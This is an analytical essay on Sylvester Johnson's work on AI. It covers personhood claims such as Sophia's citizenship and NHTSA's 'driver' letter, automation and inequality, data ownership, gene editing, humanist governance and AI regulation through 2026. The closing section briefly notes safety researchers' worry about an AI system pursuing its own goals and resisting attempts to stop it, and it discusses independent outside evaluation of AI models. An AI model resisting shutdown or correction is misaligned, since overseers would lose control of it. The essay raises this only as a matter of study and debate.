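
The write-up describes the arm as connected to Mitchell's nervous system and credits it with restoring her sense of touch, but the medical reports claim less. *Targeted reinnervation for enhanced prosthetic arm function* (Kuiken, Miller and colleagues, 2007) describes an operation that rerouted the nerves of the missing arm to muscle and skin. The chest muscle amplifies the nerves' signals, and sensors on the prosthesis translate them into movement (MIT Technology Review, 2007), so the arm does respond to her intentions. But Ledford (2007) reports that the sense of touch was in her chest, where pressing a certain area felt like someone touching her fingers, and that sending signals back from the artificial hand was still a hope. Nathan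 Copeland, who felt Barack Obama's handshake through a robotic hand, would have been a better example.

This correction does not affect Johnson's first two steps, which require only an artificial arm and a human being who uses it. The problem is the third step, where "participate" is ambiguous. The arm helps Mitchell to act, as glasses help someone to see, but it does not follow that the arm is a subject, or even part of one when it is lying on a table overnight. Surgeons have long put valves from pigs into human hearts, and the patients stay fully human, but nobody concludes that pigs might become human. A part's importance to a person is not evidence about what a similar object would be on its own.

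Gradual replacement would make a better argument. If surgeons replaced Mitchell's other limbs, then her organs and finally her brain, a little at a time, and she remained herself throughout, the result would be a human being made entirely of artificial parts. *Will We Really Know Them When We See Them* readily accepts the early stages, even for a twelve-fingered prosthetic arm that can bend steel beams. An entirely artificial brain is a much harder case, and the article finds no principled way to decide how much brain a human needs, or which parts.

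However, the two ends still differ, even without a sharp boundary between them. Even if Mitchell survived the whole process, she would still have a childhood and a family, which a newly built robot does not. Her case can show at most that being made of artificial parts does not disqualify someone from being a person. It leaves open whether any particular machine is a person.

Johnson's concern for the hybrids themselves is more convincing. In the 2019 HokieTalk he asked how to protect the human status of people who are increasingly part machine, and the Luce project asks whether others will treat them as a separate race. If a stranger smashed Mitchell's arm today, a court would have to decide whether this was vandalism or assault, and it could do so without taking a position on robots.

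### A citizen and a driver

Johnson's lecture also included two cases in which governments seem to have given machines a human status. Both shrink on inspection.

Sophia is a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, the American journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin announced that Sophia was the first robot to receive Saudi citizenship. The press release, Business Wire's *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017), mentions NEOM, a $500 billion development zone unveiled at the conference the day before, but no law and no right that came with the title. Al Diyar (2017) reported that a royal court adviser called the citizenship a symbolic gesture to present NEOM.

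DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017) reports that the Saudi culture ministry did not answer when asked what benefits the robot Sophia would receive. Saudis on social media noticed that Sophia had appeared without the headscarf and male guardian required of women. Johnson made the related point that the country often denies citizenship to immigrant workers.

In *The Political Choreography of the Sophia Robot*, Parviainen and Coeckelbergh focus on whose interests such performances serve, and point to politics and the market for social robots. The law professor Ryan Calo writes in Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018) that "pretending that a puppet is a citizen is dangerous."

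The other case is the self-driving car. Katsipoutis-Varkanis writes that in 2016 Waymo obtained approval from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to recognise autonomous cars as "drivers of record". The document, NHTSA's *Interpretation ID* (2016), is a letter to Google, whose car project later became Waymo. In the letter, NHTSA interprets existing safety standards and states that it does not approve vehicles.

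Federal rules defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, but Google's design had no steering wheel. NHTSA agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver, but only for the design Google had described. The brake standard still required a foot control, and since the system would have "neither feet nor hands", Google would need an exemption or a change in the rules. IndustryWeek's *Google Car Could Be Its Own Driver* reported that Anthony Foxx, the transport secretary, said manufacturers still had to prove their cars safe.

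NHTSA's lawyers applied the term "driver", previously used for humans, to a machine, but still classified the machine as a thing. They identified the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving" and called the system "an item of motor vehicle equipment". Johnson had pointed out the same grammatical distinction between people and things in 2015.

### Who decides, and who is right

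"The question is ultimately a political one," Johnson told the Lafayette audience. He expected the answer to come from whoever has the most money, from a seizure of political power, or from "some kind of accountability" to the most vulnerable people, who have the most to lose. He said that people also disagree about voting and marriage rights, but societies still have to settle them. This view is consistent with his historical argument in *African American Religions, 1500–2000* that "race is politics", created by colonial rule regardless of what people look like.

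This is hard to dispute as a prediction about who will decide, but it does not tell us what the right decision would be. In Johnson's own history, money and force determined that Gaspar Vaz counted as property in Cape Verde. If they were all that determined personhood, Vaz's owner would have been right about him while that held, but Johnson's condemnation of slavery makes sense only if the owner was wrong all along.

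*Will We Really Know Them When We See Them* considers a middle position, which defines persons as beings that appear to understand themselves as persons and that other persons treat as such. This definition handles slavery better than one might expect, because enslaved people recognised one another as persons even when their owners did not. It seems far too generous to chatbots, because a company can train a system to talk as if it understood itself as a person, and enough lonely customers will treat it as one.

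Legal personhood is a separate matter that politics can settle. Legislatures let companies own property and face lawsuits as legal persons, and nobody infers from this that a company has feelings. In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended considering a special legal status for robots. DW described the draft as a way to establish liability without giving robots the rights of humans. *Tool or Colleague* argues against personhood for AI and also questions the resolution's premise that robots are autonomous.

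Pope Leo XIV objects to AI personhood mainly on grounds of responsibility. On 30 October 2026, as Catholic World News reported, he warned a group of AI scientists that rights or legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility. The danger is real, since a firm whose product had injured someone would want the product held liable instead. A legislature could reduce this danger by keeping owners liable and making them insure their machines, but then it is unclear what the machine's personhood would add.

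Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk go further in *Robot Rights?* (2020). They argue that robots are artefacts through which people act, so they are not the kind of thing that anyone could grant or deny rights. They want attention to go instead to the people AI already harms through biased systems, exploited labour and lost privacy. One can reply that rights are not in fixed supply, so giving some to robots need not take any from humans, but Sophia's case suggests that public attention is more limited. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. *Should Robots Have Standing*, a collection edited by Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2022), includes both work on protections for robots and a challenge to one of the main arguments for their moral standing.

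Johnson's preference for accountability to the most vulnerable seems to put him close to Birhane and van Dijk. If machines have no interests, this principle always favours the Saudi migrant worker over Sophia. But it does not determine who counts as vulnerable. A machine that could suffer, and could neither refuse its work nor leave, would have as much to lose as anyone, and a process that consulted only humans would exclude its perspective.

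## Automation, inequality and who should govern technology

In *Technology Innovation and AI Ethics* and the interview that followed it, Johnson argued that the people with the most to lose from AI may be those whose work it can do. He expects AI to make the world much richer, but he fears that a few owners will keep most of the gains, and that a country that already treats prisoners and the poor as expendable will come to treat displaced workers the same way.

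### From new wealth to expendable people

Johnson starts from other people's forecasts that digital technology would add about $100 trillion to world output in ten years, about $15 trillion of it from AI. The $100 trillion figure seems to come from a 2017 paper by Barry Hughes and colleagues. For the AI figure, he cites Forbes and the consultancy PwC, which put it at $15.7 trillion, and he notes that McKinsey's estimate was nearer $13 trillion.

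The two numbers are not comparable. PwC was estimating how much larger the world economy would be in one year, 2030. The $100 trillion has to be a total over many years, because it is more than the world produced in 2019. AI's share of that total could therefore be very different from 15%.

Johnson's view of who will get the money relies on Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, who expects AI to widen the gap between rich and poor both within countries and between regions. In the Association of Research Libraries interview, Johnson predicts that most of the $100 trillion will belong to a small number of companies in the United States and China, while machines take over paid work, including work that now supports middle-class families.

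Johnson cites the economist Joseph Stiglitz's view that the relationship between capital and politics in America breeds contempt for the poor. He adds that American governments have spent billions more on prisons and on policing the poor than on educating them or caring for their health. Unless this changes, he says in the interview, the country will probably treat people "for whom there is no place in an innovation economy" the same way.

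### How the argument looks in 2026

AI revenue has grown quickly, but investors are still covering much of the cost. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, a third of one percent of the $15 trillion in PwC's forecast. That doesn't refute the forecast, because PwC also counted gains at every firm that uses AI. OpenAI is still losing money, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web.

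Ownership does look concentrated. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26%. But Johnson's prediction about the $100 trillion goes too far, because output includes everyone's wages and the profits of every other business. A few companies could become very valuable without owning most of that output.

Johnson's early forecast about jobs was badly off. A slide from his 2017 keynote gives the full-time employment rate as 60%, and on the next slide he warns that it could fall to 9% by 2030, which would mean losing 85% of those jobs in 13 years. According to a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered, white-collar employment in the US has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

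One finding in the same report does fit Johnson's worry. The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, and the researchers think the gap comes from employers not hiring, with AI as a possible cause. People who never got a first job are easy to overlook because there was no layoff to report. Ruiz-Branch (2026) reports in *AI innovation causes inequity concerns for Illinois' Black residents* that experts expect AI to displace Black workers disproportionately, though its full effect on jobs remains unclear. They also expect Black communities to bear more of the environmental burden of data centres.

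There is historical evidence both for and against Johnson's suggestion that America would treat people displaced by automation as it treats prisoners. The prison population grew several times over in the decades when factory jobs were leaving American cities, and sociologists such as Loïc Wacquant have connected the two. But when millions of people lost their jobs in the 2020 pandemic, Congress sent cheques to most households and raised unemployment benefits. Laid-off accountants would also have more political influence than prisoners, because they are numerous and vote, while most states bar people in prison from voting.

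Johnson could reply that the pandemic payments were temporary and that everyone expected the recipients to go back to work. That reply seems right when the payments are compared with a permanent loss of jobs. Such a loss would also take away a source of power that earlier workers had, because people can't gain much by going on strike if nobody needs their labour.

Governments could keep automation from causing poverty by redistributing the gains, through taxes or by owning part of the companies. New kinds of work could also provide incomes, and such work has appeared after earlier inventions. Redistribution is the safer hope if machines keep improving, because they might be able to do the new work too.

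### Data, authorship and libraries

Johnson asks whether the law should make data sets public so that nobody can profit from them, or whether people should get a share of the money their data earns. In the interview he praises the musician will.i.am for wanting to replace "data monarchy", in which a few companies own the data, with "data democracy".

Each person's share of the money would be small. If OpenAI gave its entire annual revenue to a billion people, each would receive $50 a year, and the company would have nothing left to run its computers. Data democracy would not replace a salary, but it might still give people a say in how companies use data about them.

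He also asks who should count as the author when an AI writes a scholarly paper, and who should profit if the paper draws on research by academics. In 2019 his best example was Project Debater. AI systems now produce original research, so these questions have become practical. A US federal appeals court partly answered them in March 2025, when it ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. But if nobody owns a paper written by an AI, the advantage goes to the AI's owner, which is what Johnson was worried about.

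Johnson uses libraries as his test case. They spend billions of dollars on contracts with the publisher Elsevier, which also collects data about the people who read its journals. Elsevier publishes less than a fifth of new articles, so Johnson exaggerates when he writes that it controls access to most of the world's published research, but a university library can hardly do without it. He warns that libraries could become "tenants" of a few "data landlords", and he wants them to create and own some of the value, for the public good.

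It is less clear how libraries would do this. Johnson asks whether they should make money from their users' data "for ethical ends" but leaves the question open. A library that sold insights into its readers' habits would copy the part of Elsevier's business that readers have most reason to dislike. It could own its archives and search software without selling those insights, but it would have to find the money elsewhere.

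### Enhanced soldiers and edited genes

Johnson expects the same inequalities to reach the human body. In *Technology Innovation and AI Ethics* he writes that every major military power is racing to produce soldiers who can do more than unmodified humans. They might wear exoskeletons to carry heavier loads, take drugs to stay alert for days, or control weapons through brain implants. He thinks competition will push armies towards genetic engineering as well. According to Virginia Tech's *Do You Trust This Robot?*, he told an audience in October 2019 that humans would be "much more enhanced" within 30 years.

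Military competition may not lead to gene-edited soldiers. An army that wants something that is stronger than a human soldier and never sleeps can build a machine instead of waiting for a gene-edited child to grow up.

Johnson finds the medical case for enhancement more compelling, because it can help patients speak or move again. He takes seriously the worry that enhancement will change what people regard as a normal body and encourage prejudice against disabled people (ableism) or eugenics. But he doubts that such concerns could justify denying everyone the chance to walk or hear again. Virginia Tech's *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* quotes his colleague Ashley Shew, a disabled scholar of technology, who says biased technology can harm disabled people, among others.

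Johnson's argument works well for an adult who asks for an implant. It is much weaker for edited embryos, because parents or governments would be choosing for someone who cannot object, and choices of that kind gave eugenics its bad name. It also doesn't justify pressing hearing technology on deaf people who don't want it.

Johnson told the research libraries that designing humans from the cell upward would eventually be "the most game-changing technology in human history". In 2024 the Corporation for Public Interest Technology, which he co-founded and runs, published the *State-of-the-Field Landscape Survey*, a white paper with no named author. It argues that the ethical problems of human gene editing may easily exceed the disruption from AI, and warns about biological weapons made with both technologies.

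The white paper's best example is the gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that US regulators approved in 2023. Its list price was $2.2 million, and most people with the disease in the US are Black, so Johnson's concern about unequal access is already practical. However, the treatment changes the patient's blood cells, and children do not inherit the change. The disease also comes from a mutation in a single gene, whereas thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence slightly. Redesigning people is therefore much harder than curing sickle-cell disease, and AI is having its effects sooner. Johnson could still be right about the longer run, especially if AI speeds up biology, and inherited changes would be harder to undo than bad software.

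### Putting humanists in charge

Johnson proposes that people trained in the humanities help design and regulate technology. He wants universities to spend more on these subjects and to bring many more women and racial minorities into technology. He argues that historians know how power has worked in practice, and that scholars of race or disability know whom a new system is likely to hurt.

Much of this falls under "public interest technology", the use of technical skill for the public good. The Ford Foundation and other donors have paid for a network of universities that teach it. Non-profits and governments still have trouble finding enough technologists, and the Ford Foundation's *A Pivotal Moment* (2025) collects ideas from 60 people in the field on how to find more.

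Johnson tried to do this at Virginia Tech through Tech for Humanity, which the university launched in 2019 across all nine of its colleges. The plan was to do research, bring scholars together with decision-makers and prepare students to guide technology, according to *‘Tech for Humanity’ to ensure technologies serve humanity* in Augusta Free Press. Johnson also worked on an undergraduate minor, according to a League of Women Voters biography, and by July 2024 he was directing a new curriculum with money from the Mellon Foundation, The Chautauquan Daily reported. It would take years to find out whether graduates of these programs build anything differently.

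In Virginia Tech Magazine's *The Intersection Of*, Hester, a colleague of Johnson's who studies immigration, gives an example of how a scholar and a technology company might approach a problem differently. Asked to deal with problems at a border, the company will probably offer more surveillance. Hester would first ask what is causing the problems, and the solution might not require new technology, which an engineer with a contract to build cameras is in a poor position to recommend.

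But the difference here comes from the contract as much as from the training, since a historian on the company's payroll would have the same reason to keep quiet. Johnson's own scholarship also gives good reason to doubt that the humanities make people wise about power, or that today's humanities scholars should be trusted with AI. His first book is about Christians who read an ancient text carefully and used its story of Noah's son Ham to explain racial hierarchy. Writers and scholars also gave defenders of slavery the theory of fetishism.

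Johnson can answer that the fields he values most, such as ethnic studies and gender studies, developed partly to expose that record. He says in the interview that knowledge should exist "for the sake of people" and criticises humanists who think their subjects should not solve problems. This answer helps, but it means he is in effect recommending humanists who share his politics. Many other humanists would disagree with him about prisons or immigration, and a degree in history can't settle who is right.

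Johnson's recent work has a better answer, which is to move some authority away from experts. He signed one section of Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*. The paper's theory comes from Meme Styles, founder of the data-justice organisation Measure, who argues that the people closest to a harm usually notice it first and that institutions tend not to believe them until it has spread. Johnson adds that these people need "genuine power to interrupt" a system, not just a chance to comment on it.

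Measure has tried this in Austin, Texas, where about 409 residents took part in five meetings in 2025 and 2026 and produced briefs for the city's AI policy. It is also testing the method with 13 community organisations, whose members check AI-generated research material for stereotypes and errors before using it. The results are incomplete, and all the evidence so far comes from people involved in the work.

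The approach suits a benefits system that wrongly turns people away, because those people know something has gone wrong. It is less useful for harms that nobody has yet experienced, or that victims can't trace to a machine. A job applicant rarely learns why a program rejected the application. Finding out takes access to the system and someone who can analyse it, so Johnson is right to say he is not arguing against technical expertise.

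### Who pays for ethics?

The people Johnson wants to restrain also fund some of the work he admires. In 2019 he welcomed gifts from Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone. Schwarzman gave more than $188 million for a humanities centre at Oxford with an institute for AI ethics, and had earlier given $350 million to MIT. If concentrated wealth is the danger, it is awkward for an institute meant to guard against it to depend on a billionaire's money.

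The Corporation for Public Interest Technology tries to earn the money instead. It is a public benefit company, a legal form that requires directors to consider the public as well as shareholders. In its posts, it advertises a tool for learning about bias in AI, a weekly newsletter and a team of experts who help organisations develop AI ethically (Corporation for Public Interest Technology, 2025). The 2024 white paper, which it prepared for the New Venture Fund and a network of universities, mostly surveys what such firms could sell: audits of algorithms, checks on software before a client buys it, advice on data, and training.

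Its most concrete proposal is a "Tech Ethics Maturity Model" for government contractors, modelled on the Pentagon's cybersecurity certificates. A company at the lowest level would need basic guidelines and staff training. The next level would add regular internal audits and public reports, and higher levels would require outside audits. This could work because governments buy a lot of technology and can refuse to buy from firms that fall short.

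Companies usually pay their own auditors, which is a weakness of this approach. The white paper acknowledges the problem and cites a warning that even formally independent assessors may soften their judgments to stay on good terms with the industry. The paper itself comes from a firm that would profit from greater demand for ethics services. Publicly funding auditors, or having a regulator assign them, would address the conflict of interest better than relying on good intentions.

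Johnson has continued to speak about money and governance. In December 2024 he discussed surveillance, AI and the future of the humanities with three scholars of religion on the podcast Religion & (2024). His Phillips Lecture of 20 October 2025 was titled "Governing the Ethical Future of AI: Automation, Humanity, and Democracy". In its announcement, UNC Charlotte said he would draw on his experience as a chief executive to suggest a way forward. The university also asked what will become of "the massive wealth that technology might create", a question Johnson had raised six years earlier.

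### From "no regulatory framework" to many laws

In 2019 Johnson wrote that there was "no regulatory framework for governing technology innovation". This was too strong even then, because the European Union's data protection law, which had applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions about people. He was right that hardly any law dealt specifically with AI and that companies were mostly offering promises. Among the examples he found encouraging was Google's 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which Google dropped in February 2025.

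Several governments have since regulated AI. New York City has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023. China issued rules for generative AI that year, and the European Parliament adopted the EU's AI Act in March 2024. The Act treats systems for hiring or credit scoring as high-risk and requires makers to show that these systems comply before selling them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as The Paypers has reported. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

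American rules are also fragile. The white paper predicted that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would create much of the demand for ethics services, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June, Johnson's company shared an appeal against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban. In his section of the 2026 essay, Johnson writes that federal actions have continued to challenge state laws and that regulation typically arrives after a system is in use. The EU's rules are an exception, at least in principle, because they require checks before a system is sold.

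None of these laws addresses Johnson's main argument from 2019. They deal with discrimination, privacy and dangerous systems, and a company could obey every one of them while automating millions of jobs and keeping the proceeds. Tax, welfare and competition law are the tools for that problem, but Johnson has written much less about how to use them.

### Loss of control over AI

Johnson comes closest to expressing the fear that humans could lose control of AI in *The Transformers*, an essay he wrote around 2020 for Virginia Tech. He warns that machines might one day launch or answer attacks so fast that keeping humans involved would become impractical. He says the era in which humans alone shaped society "is over", because algorithms working with people will increasingly make the major decisions. He mentions Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among those urging society to prepare.

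In these passages people hand over control because machines are faster or process more information. Many AI safety researchers also worry about a system that pursues its own goals and resists attempts to stop it. Johnson doesn't say in his remarks how likely he thinks that is. *Media invite* (2020), a Virginia Tech talk announcement, refers to "grand claims of AI taking over the world", but a press officer may have chosen the wording.

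His company's white paper calls the extent of existential risk from AI "a subject of serious debate" and argues that talk of such risk helps large companies attract investment and present themselves as the ones to trust with it. The paper accepts that AI poses serious national and global risks, but warns that too much attention to them could hide bias and exploitation. Its criticism of how companies use the fear is fair, but has no bearing on whether the fear is justified, since a claim can be both convenient for a company and true.

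The two camps want some of the same things. The white paper mostly praises the AI company Anthropic but criticises it for judging the safety of its own models, and calls for independent audits. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Johnson also wants people wronged by a benefits program to have the power to interrupt the system. An operator would need the same power if an AI stopped following instructions.
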